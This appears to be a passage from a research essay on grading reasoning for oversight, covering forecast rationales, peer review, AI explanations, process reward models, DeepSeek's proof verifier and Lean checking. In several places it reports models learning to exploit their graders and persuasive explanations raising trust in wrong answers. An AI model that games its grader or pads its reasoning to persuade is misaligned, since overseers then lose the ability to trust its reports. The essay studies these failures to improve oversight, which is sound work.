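| All five forecasts | 24.4% | 0.060 | 12% | 0.014 |
| Without the 80% forecast | 10.5% | 0.011 | 11% | 0.012 |

Removing the bad forecast corrects the mean but hardly changes the median. To improve the median further, the overseer would have to know which of the four reasonable forecasts is best, and the score is little help with that. Selection also has a drawback, because a pool of ten forecasts has fewer independent errors to cancel out than a pool of thirty.

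Selecting people by their average EQM score over the season worked better, as did selecting them by past accuracy. In the original data, a person's average score separated good forecasters from middling ones as well as middling from bad, so it added information that the median could not. However, those averages included rationales that people wrote after the forecasts in the pool. There may also be better ways to use the text, since *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) found justifications useful for pooling.

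### Why excellence is harder to see

The way the researchers measured accuracy could explain part of the asymmetry, because it leaves good forecasts little room to stand out. If the crowd says 10% and the event does not happen, a perfect forecaster beats the crowd by only 0.01, while someone who said 90% trails it by 0.80. But the asymmetry also appeared in the 2025 data, which used ranks that space forecasts evenly from worst to best, so the accuracy measure can't be the only cause.

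A more basic reason is that a reader learns much more from finding a flaw in an argument than from finding none. If a conclusion depends on five steps, one false step leaves the conclusion unsupported, but a reader who finds no false step may have missed one.

The markers fit this explanation. The marker with the largest positive weight, alignment between forecast and rationale, appeared in nearly every rationale, so it mostly identifies the few that lack it. Some techniques that might distinguish outstanding work were too rare to use. Fewer than 1% of rationales broke the problem into parts and estimated each one, or assessed how reliable a source was. The score may be poor at recognizing such work partly because the archive contained so few visible examples.

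The best forecasters may also rely on knowledge they don't write down. Someone who understands how a particular parliament schedules its votes might write one confident sentence, and so might someone who is guessing. If short texts are the problem, reading many texts by the same person should help. It did in the original data, where accuracy kept rising through the top third of forecasters. In the 2025 data, accuracy rose by only 0.01 in the top third, too little to distinguish from chance, so support for this explanation is mixed.

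The grader can fall short as well. Karvetski and colleagues deliberately kept the markers general so that they would work on any topic. The marker for fact-based reasoning, for example, measures whether most statements contain verifiable details, not whether those details are correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than GPT-4o on single forecasts, but it applied the same checklist. The 2025 rationales did contain information that the EQM score missed, since human readers who had made their own forecasts separated the good from the very good slightly better than the score did. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, describes a similar problem among people, which he calls the "flawed evaluator". People who judge expertise often have gaps in their own that prevent them from recognizing superior ideas.

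Peer review is a comparable case, with long texts and specialist readers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) followed papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference, a leading machine learning venue. Reviewers' quality scores correlated with later citations at .22 among the 680 rejected papers that could be traced, and at .05, indistinguishable from zero, among the 414 accepted papers. Reviewers seemed able to tell weak papers from mediocre ones but not good papers from important ones. The comparison is loose because citations measure influence, not correctness. Accepted papers also have a narrow range of scores, which tends to lower a correlation.

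*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that authors know things that readers don't. Su and colleagues asked 1,342 researchers with several submissions to another machine learning conference to rank their own papers. The accepted papers that authors ranked highest later received 27 citations on average, and those they ranked lowest received 14. When Su and colleagues split each author's papers by reviewers' final scores instead, the averages were 26 and 18, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

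However, the reviewers did no better on rejected papers, where the averages were 10 and 9. Cortes and Lawrence found otherwise, but they compared papers across the whole conference, while this test compared papers by the same author. The asymmetry is better established for forecasts than for peer review.

A more knowledgeable grader might reduce the problem. Today's best models have far more knowledge than GPT-4o, and specialized systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. Such a system could recognize an excellent forecast by making its own and comparing the two. But it would then be checking the answer, and overseers most need to grade reasoning on questions where no available grader can check the answer.

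### Would the score work on an AI's rationale?

These correlations do not show that adopting the markers makes anyone more accurate. The closest thing to a test is that the tournament's organizers randomly assigned some newcomers to training in probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. Training raised the scores on five markers, including those for statistical reasoning and fact-based writing, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, at −0.12 and −0.13 standard deviations.

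Those five markers have almost no weight in the EQM score, so the experiment didn't test what would happen if people learned to avoid flaws that affect the score more, such as oversimplifying. But it does show that people can add features experts recommend to their rationales without making better forecasts. Similarly, the process group in the accountability experiment wrote well-rated rationales but made weaker forecasts.

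The subject matter is another obstacle. The weights come from short notes on geopolitics, and some of them reflect the format of a tournament. Attention to timing, for example, probably helps because every question has a deadline, and many possible events become less likely as it approaches. That attention would help little with the council member's question about police budgets, which concerns the effects of a policy. The AI's rationale is also a full page instead of 35 words, which gives a grader more to examine but also makes it easier for a weak argument to look thorough.

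The biggest difference is that people wrote these forecasts. They had no reason to please GPT-4o, and most wrote quickly, so their mistakes were often easy to see. Some relied on a gut feeling and said so. A current language model would probably make few mistakes of that kind, and it can supply precedents and counterarguments whether or not they influenced its answer. If its rationales for wrong answers are as tidy as those for right ones, there may be no visibly weak bottom third, which is where nearly all of the score's information about single forecasts was.

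## What human raters reward and how far they agree

Most overseers will read an AI's rationale themselves instead of scoring it with a sixty-item checklist. Karvetski and colleagues tested how well such readers do by comparing human ratings of rationales with the same rationales' EQM scores. In the tournament's final season, 2014–15, forecasters rated rationales for questions they had already answered themselves. Without seeing the writer's probability, they scored each rationale from 1 to 5 for how useful it was and how well it applied the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines.

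Karvetski and colleagues kept 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, about 11 readers for each. They later did the same with the 2025 forecasting experiment, in which readers rated how much a rationale helped them update their own forecasts. The table shows how closely the average rating and the EQM score tracked accuracy in each dataset.

| Correlation with accuracy | Human ratings | EQM score |
|---|---|---|
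| Single forecasts, 2014–15 | .07 | .23 |
| Forecasters, 2014–15 | .40 | .50 |
| Single forecasts, 2025 | .19 | .16 |
| Forecasters, 2025 | .33 | .46 |

In the 2014–15 data, the ratings accounted for about half of 1% of the variation in accuracy between individual forecasts. They were much better at identifying accurate forecasters. Among forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the correlations were .40 and .50, but that gap could be due to chance because there were only 141 of them. The gap was clearer among the 242 forecasters with at least five rated rationales, where the correlations were .36 and .48.

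The ratings were slightly informative about single forecasts, but only at the bottom of the scale. Forecasts in the lowest-rated ninth trailed the crowd by 0.10 Brier points and those in the third-lowest ninth by 0.05, while within the middle and top thirds a higher rating made no detectable difference. An overseer could have used the ratings as a weak screen for bad forecasts but would have gained nothing by picking the best-rated rationale.

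The comparison was somewhat unfair to the readers. GPT-4o was given the probability, so it could use it to check whether a forecast fit its argument. The EQM weights also came from three earlier seasons of known outcomes, while the readers had only the guidelines and their own experience. Nobody asked the readers which forecasts would prove accurate. A long note full of relevant news may be very useful to another forecaster even if its writer drew the wrong conclusion from that news.

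### Right features, wrong weights

The readers' preferences were mostly sound. They gave higher ratings to rationales with concrete facts and attention to timing, both of which went with better forecasts. They gave lower ratings to rationales that relied on gut feeling, oversimplified the situation or offered evidence for only one outcome, all of which went with worse forecasts.

Readers gave some features too much weight and others too little. Length, measured as the square root of the word count, correlated at .62 with ratings but at −.03 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Readers rewarded length almost as strongly as they rewarded facts (.64). They barely penalized extreme confidence, although it was the strongest predictor of an inaccurate forecast after controlling for the other features. Karvetski and colleagues used the same features to fit one formula predicting ratings and another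 predicting accuracy, and the two sets of weights correlated at only .06.

A simplified example shows how readers can notice the right features and still give nearly useless ratings. Suppose that facts (*F*), overconfidence (*C*) and length (*L*) vary independently from one rationale to the next, each measured in standard deviations. Suppose the best available prediction of accuracy is *F* − 2*C*, while readers rate each rationale by *F* + *L*. They are right to reward facts, and they never reward overconfidence. But the correlation between their ratings and the best prediction is only

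1 / (√2 × √5) ≈ .32.

If the best prediction correlates with actual accuracy at .23, the readers' ratings will correlate with actual accuracy at .32 × .23, or about .07. With these hypothetical weights, ignoring one important feature and rewarding one irrelevant feature is enough to produce a gap as large as the real one.

In the full archive, people who wrote more tended to be more accurate over a season, with a modest correlation of .24, but the length of a rationale was almost no help in judging the individual forecast. That may partly explain why the ratings were better at identifying accurate forecasters than accurate forecasts. Among human volunteers, a long rationale is probably a sign of effort. A language model can produce a page as easily as a paragraph, so the length of its rationale depends more on its training and instructions than on how carefully it worked.

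A rubric can instead lead raters to penalize length. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) developed yes-or-no criteria for explanations, including conciseness, and tested them on explanations by people and six language models. The models' explanations failed mainly because they were too wordy, and only rarely because of poor word choice or cohesion. But if length has nothing to do with accuracy, raters should ignore it, which may be harder than following a rule for or against it.

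Readers may weigh features better when they can check the content. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) examined which qualities predicted people's choices between pairs of AI responses, mostly to mathematical and logical questions. Correctness and plausibility were among the strongest predictors. They define plausibility as whether a rationale sounds right, regardless of whether it is true. Readers can't check correctness on the council member's question, so plausibility would have more influence on their choice.

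### When readers beat the checklist

In the 2025 experiment, human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the EQM score did. They were also informative across the whole scale, whereas the EQM score clearly separated forecasts only at the bottom. Average accuracy rank rose by 0.07 from the lowest to the highest group in the bottom third of the ratings, and by 0.03 in each of the other two thirds.

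The readers still rewarded length, which was again the feature most closely associated with their ratings, at .53. A bias toward length therefore doesn't always make ratings uninformative. The new question may have helped, since "Did this help you update?" is closer to accuracy than "Did this apply the guidelines?" The EQM score was also at a disadvantage because its weights came from the old tournament.

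The writers' incentives may matter too. Some of the 2014–15 rationale writers were in the process and hybrid groups of the accountability experiment, so their scores depended on readers' ratings. If they learned to write what readers liked, the ratings would have become a poorer guide to the accuracy of their forecasts. But the 2025 data include only 24 questions, so the difference between the two datasets may partly reflect the choice of questions.

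The ratings and the EQM score correlated at only .26 in 2025. Given their correlations with each other and with single-forecast accuracy, the best weighted combination of the two would have correlated with that accuracy at about .22, compared with .19 for ratings alone. An overseer with access to both would have reason to use both, but finding the right weights again requires questions with known outcomes.

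The EQM score remained the better measure for judging forecasters. This may be because readers who have studied a question can spot a missed fact or outdated news, which helps them judge that forecast but reveals less about the writer's general skill. The EQM markers cover general habits, which show up more clearly over many rationales.

### What averaging can fix

Individual raters disagreed a great deal. Karvetski and colleagues compared 850 pairs of raters who had both scored at least 100 of the same rationales in 2014–15. On the five-point scale, the average correlation between two raters was .33 and the average kappa was .24. The average kappa was .12 when scores were split into high and low.

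Averaging several raters reduces this kind of noise. If two raters correlate at *r*, the *Spearman–Brown formula* estimates the reliability of an average over *k* raters, meaning how well it would correlate with the average of another *k* raters like them:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = .33 and *k* = 11, the result is about .84, so two panels of eleven readers would largely agree on which rationales were good, even though two individual readers would often disagree.

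Disagreement among raters therefore does not explain why their ratings tracked accuracy so poorly. Removing all the remaining noise would raise the correlation with single-forecast accuracy only from .07 to about .08. Averaging cancels preferences that raters don't share but keeps the ones they do, including a preference for length. A single reader's ratings reflect both kinds of preference and, by the same arithmetic, would correlate with accuracy at only about .04.

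American intelligence agencies grade their own reports in a similar way. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets nine standards for analytic writing, such as explaining uncertainty, considering alternatives and arguing logically. According to the National Intelligence University (2024), evaluators grade a sample of each agency's reports on a four-point scale for each standard. Van Gelder (2019) describes the official procedure, in which two raters discuss a report and agree on its scores before a third checks them.

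In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested whether newcomers could apply these standards consistently. Postgraduate students used a slightly simplified version of the official rubric to score reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students scoring each report. After reading the rubric for half an hour, the students reached an *intraclass correlation* of only .29, where 0 means no consistent agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Their scores also correlated at .29 with the judgments of more experienced evaluators.

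In a second experiment, Marcoci and colleagues had new students spend 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on how to score a practice report. Agreement rose to .61, and so did the correlation with the experienced evaluators. This probably overstates the value of the exercise, because the researchers reused the reports that had produced the least agreement the first time, and such extreme results tend to improve on a second attempt. The students scoring each report had also just practiced together, so they may have learned one another's interpretation of the rubric. The main comparison used only ten reports, and the margin of error runs from below zero to .89.

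The students improved most on standards such as explaining uncertainty and considering alternatives. They still disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments and the logic of the argument, which are arguably what an overseer most needs to assess. Agreement also depended on the scoring formula. In the second experiment, it was .49 instead of .61 when Marcoci and colleagues gave more weight to evidence and reasoning than to communication.

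Larger panels help here too. When fifteen trained raters scored 64 reports using much the same rubric, reliability was .37 for a single rater's score, .61 for the average of three raters and .90 for the average of all fifteen. An overseer can therefore get a stable grade by adding raters. None of these ICD 203 studies tested whether reports with better grades reach more accurate conclusions.

### Specialists who reject each other's choices

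More expertise does not remove the disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees with different reviewers. Both committees reached a decision on 166 papers.

| | Committee 2 accepted | Committee 2 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepted | 22 | 21 |
| Committee 1 rejected | 22 | 101 |

The two committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%, which corresponds to a kappa of about .33. Each committee would have accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted, although the sample was small and the true figure could be anywhere from just under 40% to just over 60%. This was partly because individual reviewers had different tastes. After adjusting for harsh and lenient scorers, Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in scores came from opinions particular to each reviewer.

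The conference had grown considerably by 2021, when it repeated the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that a different committee would again have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of papers, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026).

Committee 2 rejected 82% of the papers that Committee 1 rejected, but it rejected 73% of all the papers, so much of that agreement would have happened by chance. The table therefore doesn't show that reviewers agree about weak papers and disagree about strong ones. The evidence that reviewers are better at spotting weak work is that their scores weakly predicted later citations for rejected papers but didn't predict them for accepted ones.

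Even among accepted papers, some of the reviewers' answers predicted citations. Their yes-or-no judgments of whether a paper might have a major impact correlated with citations at .16, and their confidence in their own reviews had the strongest correlation, at .25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which may also attract more citations. If so, the confidence scores may partly measure clear writing, which can attract citations without making a result more likely to be true.

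Cortes and Lawrence also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree and still choose badly. When errors are unavoidable, Cortes and Lawrence argue, it can be better for reviewers to make different ones, so that the same kind of paper does not lose out every time. This gives an overseer a reason to choose raters with different backgrounds, even if their kappa is lower. Intensive training on one rubric could raise agreement by teaching raters to miss the same errors.

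### Longer explanations and more confident readers

The tournament readers rated other people's rationales. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how people respond to explanations by AI. Its 301 participants, few of whom were likely to know the answers, read a model's explanation and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now far behind the best systems.

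People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues then varied how long the explanations were and how much confidence they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a more direct form of the tournament readers' bias, because these participants were judging correctness instead of usefulness.

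Other experiments compare AI answers with and without an explanation, and several find a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy was 48.8% once they also saw an explanation, although their confidence had risen over the course of the experiment. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but that this reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones.

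Adding an explanation may not always make people more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw either of two kinds of explanation were about as confident in their decisions as people who saw none, with averages between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7. That experiment did not isolate the effect of length, so it doesn't directly contradict Steyvers and colleagues.

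Explanations may also help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the correct answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. People who also saw the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working toward an answer, accepted 76% of the correct answers and about 55% of the wrong ones. The traces raised acceptance of correct answers far more than acceptance of wrong ones, though with 25 people in each group these differences are uncertain. The paper's own conclusion is less favorable: reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct.

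Steyvers and colleagues made explanations more informative by matching their wording to the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, so that an explanation sounded unsure when the model was unsure. People's estimates of the model's accuracy then came closer to its true accuracy, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This works only if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to correctness, which the researchers could check because they had an answer key. An explanation of the police budget estimate could use the same cautious wording, but without an answer key, the council member couldn't check in the same way whether the caution was warranted.

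## Step-by-step grading in mathematics

Mathematics is the most favorable case for grading reasoning, because valid steps from true premises guarantee a true conclusion. A grader who confirms every step has therefore confirmed the answer, whereas in forecasting good reasoning only makes a correct answer more likely.

A single bad step can invalidate a whole proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. An overall impression of quality does little to reveal such an error, so a grader has to check individual steps.

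*PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step-level grading has concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. The reasoning on the council member's page has no such definite test. For example, "fewer patrols will lead to more burglaries" may be a reasonable step even if it doesn't follow from anything before it.

### Training a model to grade steps

A *process reward model* is a language model trained to score each step of a solution. An *outcome-supervised reward model* instead learns only from whether each solution reached the right final answer.

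Suppose a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is *x*, then *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5, so 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7) = 6*x* − 14 and *x* = 14. Now suppose a model fails to double the 7, writes 5*x* = 6*x* − 7 and answers 7. The process reward model learns which line is wrong, whereas the outcome-supervised model learns only that the solution is.

To train a process reward model, people read solutions and label the steps as correct or incorrect, usually stopping at the first error. The model learns to predict those labels. Given a new solution, it estimates the probability that each step is correct. Multiplying these estimates gives a score for the whole solution. Four steps rated .99, .98, .99 and .99 give a score of .95. If the third step gets .10 instead, the score falls to about .10. An overseer can use these scores to pick the best of many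 solutions.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of training. It used grade school word problems with whole-number answers. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which produced 9,856 step labels.

The researchers also varied how they trained the model that wrote the solutions. One version learned from whether its final answers were right, and another imitated worked solutions written by people. Each wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

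| How the solver learned | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From final answers | Reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From worked solutions | Reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From worked solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

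The two solvers' final answers were about equally accurate, but their reasoning differed in quality, which an overseer who checked only the answers would have missed. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough because the raters disagreed even about grade school arithmetic. The 12.4% in the third row would be 2.1% if both raters had to find an error and 22.8% if only one had to.

The choice of reward model made much less difference than the choice of solver. The reward model trained on answers had largely learned to grade steps. Its scores agreed more closely with the annotators' step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. This is probably because a bad step in simple arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, so spotting the first is a good way to predict the second. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to these problems.

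Step labels had a clearer advantage on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained versions of GPT-4 as reward models for MATH, a set of competition-style problems. People labeled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly chose solutions that the current process reward model rated highly despite their wrong answers, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each.

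The finished process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from, up to 1,860 per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

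Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was not entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. The model trained on step labels still performed better than the one trained with an answer key, partly because an answer key marks solutions as correct even when they reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When the large model instead labeled whole solutions as right or wrong, the reward model trained on those labels did better than the one trained with the answer key, but still worse than the one trained on step labels.

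The experiment is good evidence about using the scores to pick the best answer, but it provides little evidence about training on them, because Lightman and colleagues never trained the solver that way. They also counted a pick as correct whenever its final answer was right, so the results don't show how often the chosen reasoning was valid.

Labeling 800,000 steps by hand is expensive, and researchers soon found ways to avoid it. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes one in which a model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step counts as reliable if most continuations reach the right answer. These labels contain errors, because a model can recover from a bad step or reach the right answer for a bad reason. The method also works only on problems with known answers.

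*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those they were trained on, and did worse than ordinary language models prompted to critique a solution step by step.

A more recent method has the grader write out its reasoning before it judges. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model this way on only 3,200 solutions labeled right or wrong. The model scored 77.7 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, far above earlier graders trained on answers alone. Like Uesato and colleagues' reward model, it learned about steps from answers alone. That may depend on how closely steps and answers are connected in mathematics.

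### Rewarding answers, then returning to proofs

By early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek, a leading developer of open models, had given up on rewarding steps. It trained an early version of its R1 model with simple rules that checked whether the final answer was right and the output had the required format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes why DeepSeek dropped process reward models, which grade each step. Outside textbook problems, it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate one is correct. DeepSeek also concluded that a model trained against such a grader would inevitably learn to exploit it, and that retraining the grader to keep up would make the training process more complicated.

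The last two objections apply to training, not to screening or picking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the problem with another kind of learned grader, a reward model for helpfulness. The model trained against it learned to exploit the grader's flaws, which could make the trained model worse at complex reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns about training directly on step scores.

Rewarding only final answers avoids those problems but does not penalize faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Such reasoning can be common outside mathematics, as Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) showed in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*. Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023, correctly answered 59% of yes-or-no questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4, which had the relevant facts, judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those correct answers.

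Guessing accounts for much of this. The model got 41% of the questions wrong. If all of those answers were guesses, and guesses are right half the time, then it got another 41% right by luck. That leaves 18% that it answered correctly without guessing, which is less than a third of its correct answers.

Kawabata and Sugawara then tested whether graders could find the valid reasoning. Each grader chose among five solutions: one with a right answer and valid reasoning, two with right answers and invalid reasoning, and two with wrong answers. A grader trained on final answers chose the valid solution 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Training on rationales that Llama-2 itself had picked in repeated comparisons raised this to 39%, although too many rounds of comparison seemed to favor longer rationales.

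A related experiment gradually replaced the grader's training examples with ones whose reasoning GPT-4 had approved. The grader became better at finding valid reasoning, but it chose right answers only about as often as before. So on these questions, a grader could get better at judging reasoning without getting better at judging correctness. This is especially likely with yes-or-no questions, because so many invalid arguments end in the right answer.

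Stronger models have the problem too. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) cites 2025 research in which frontier models often failed to give a valid argument even when their final answer was correct. An overseer might not mind an invalid argument for a calculation, but many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to check.

For that reason, DeepSeek returned to grading reasoning in late 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), it trained a *verifier*, a model that lists a proof's faults and scores the proof. The score is 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The verifier grades the whole proof, which avoids the problem of dividing an argument into steps.

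The verifier first learned to match scores from mathematical experts. If an expert scored a proof *s* and the verifier scored it *s*′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|. This reward did not depend on the faults the verifier listed, so a verifier could get the full reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0 while objecting to a fault that did not exist. Recchia and colleagues raised the same concern about oversight experiments.

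DeepSeek addressed this by adding a second model, the *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the faults the verifier reports are real and justify its score. Shao and colleagues multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault lowered the reward even when the score was right. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. Because the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, the figure is partly circular.

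The company then used the verifier to train a model to write proofs. The model also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for acknowledging an error than for claiming that a flawed proof was correct. As its proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues produced these by running the verifier many times on each new proof and using the meta-verifier to confirm the faults the verifier reported. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely.

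On the hardest problems, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed 64 checks or it ran out of attempts. If each check missed a particular error 20% of the time, and the checks were independent, the chance of all 64 missing it would be less than one in a million. But the same model runs all 64 checks, so an error it cannot detect could pass every time.

Human experts therefore graded the final proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These results show that training against a grader of reasoning can work, at least when experts supply the first labels and the grader improves along with the model. Other systems have since gone far beyond competition problems, but this one is unusually informative because its developer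 explained how the grading worked.

### How well general-purpose models grade proofs

Most overseers would use an ordinary language model as the grader, not one trained for grading. Researchers have built several benchmarks to test how well such models grade, including the Open Proof Corpus and IMO-GradingBench in 2025. Graders usually work from detailed instructions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes the instructions used by MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics. The grader scores each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme written for that problem. It must accept valid alternative methods and give credit for a claim only if the proof justifies it. The instructions also forbid comments on the writing or on how brilliant the proof is, which might help prevent the kind of bias that made forecasters favor long rationales.

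Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct solutions and planted errors in them, such as using a lemma without justifying it, so they knew what each grader should find. They measured agreement with a form of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

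Two human experts reached a kappa of .76 with each other, far higher than the kappa between pairs of forecasters who rated rationales in the tournament. The experts gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. With the standard methods, no AI grader reached .70, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme. Without those aids, the best reached only .53.

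The second figure better reflects an overseer's situation, since someone who already has a correct solution rarely needs the AI's. The aids may also hide differences between graders. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* found that cheap models graded as accurately as frontier models when both had a reference solution, whereas a concurrent study found cheap models about 10% less accurate. A grader who has a correct solution can do much of the job by comparison, which takes less mathematical skill than finding the error without one.

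AI graders also tended to be too generous. In one comparison by Ospanov and colleagues, three of four models gave proofs an average of 1.4 to 2.2 points too many out of 7, even when each model graded every proof 16 times and took the most common score. Repeated grading made the scores steadier but did little to reduce the bias. Having the model argue for each possible score and then judge those arguments worked better, but that method needs a reference solution.

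Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the errors a model makes itself, and six problems are a narrow test. The four models compared, including Gemini 3 Pro, are also weaker than the best systems of late 2026. The results are better evidence of how much graders depend on a reference solution than of how well today's best models grade.

### Why long proofs are harder to grade

Competition proofs are short compared with research proofs. In Fortune (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that a delicate 150-page proof needs hundreds of steps, and that language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible-sounding filler. A grader that looks reliable on a single step can be nearly useless over hundreds of steps.

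Suppose half of proofs are sound and the other half contain exactly one bad step. A grader catches the bad step 80% of the time, wrongly flags 1% of good steps, and rejects any proof with a flagged step. A sound proof of *n* steps passes with probability 0.99ⁿ. A flawed one passes with probability 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, because the grader has to miss the bad step and flag none of the good ones.

| Length of proof | Sound proofs that pass | Flawed proofs that pass | Share of passing proofs that are sound |
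|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 82% | 17% | 83% |
| 100 steps | 37% | 7% | 83% |

A sound proof of any length is about five times (0.99/0.2) as likely to pass as a flawed one, so length does not change how far the overseer can trust a proof that passes. But the grader rejects more sound proofs as they get longer. At 100 steps it rejects 63% of them, so a rejection is much weaker evidence of a flaw than it would be for a short proof.

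A second check of each flagged step, like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, helps with this problem. If it cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of good steps and the grader still caught 80% of bad steps, about 90% of sound 100-step proofs would pass. But flawed proofs would also pass more often, 18% of the time, so the share of passing proofs that are sound would stay at 83%. To raise that share, the grader has to catch more of the real errors. The next three sections consider how hard that is when an argument is persuasive, when a model has learned to please its grader, and when critics help look for errors.

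The example favors long proofs by assuming they have no more errors than short ones. Suppose instead that each step has about a 3.4% chance of being bad, so that half of all 20-step proofs are sound. Only 3% of 100-step proofs would then be sound. The same grader would pass about 2% of 100-step proofs, and only about half of those would be sound, compared with 87% at 20 steps. To trust a long argument, an overseer needs a grader that almost never misses a bad step.

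### Proofs that a computer can check

Software can meet that standard if someone writes the proof in a formal language. The most widely used one for recent AI mathematics is Lean, a programming language in which a small core program tests every step against fixed logical rules. Apart from bugs, it catches every bad step and never flags a valid one, so it checks long proofs as reliably as short ones. The proof can't have any gaps, so it can be enormous. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines.

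The October 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows how much such a check can differ from a reader's grade. As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains, the conjecture roughly states that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable. An OpenAI model proved it, and the company released a Lean version of the proof with the paper.

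Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. He quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She found many of its citations irrelevant, and complained that it relied on earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results did not rule out doing so. An overseer who screened papers by the quality of their written reasoning might well have rejected this one, even though it proved the theorem.

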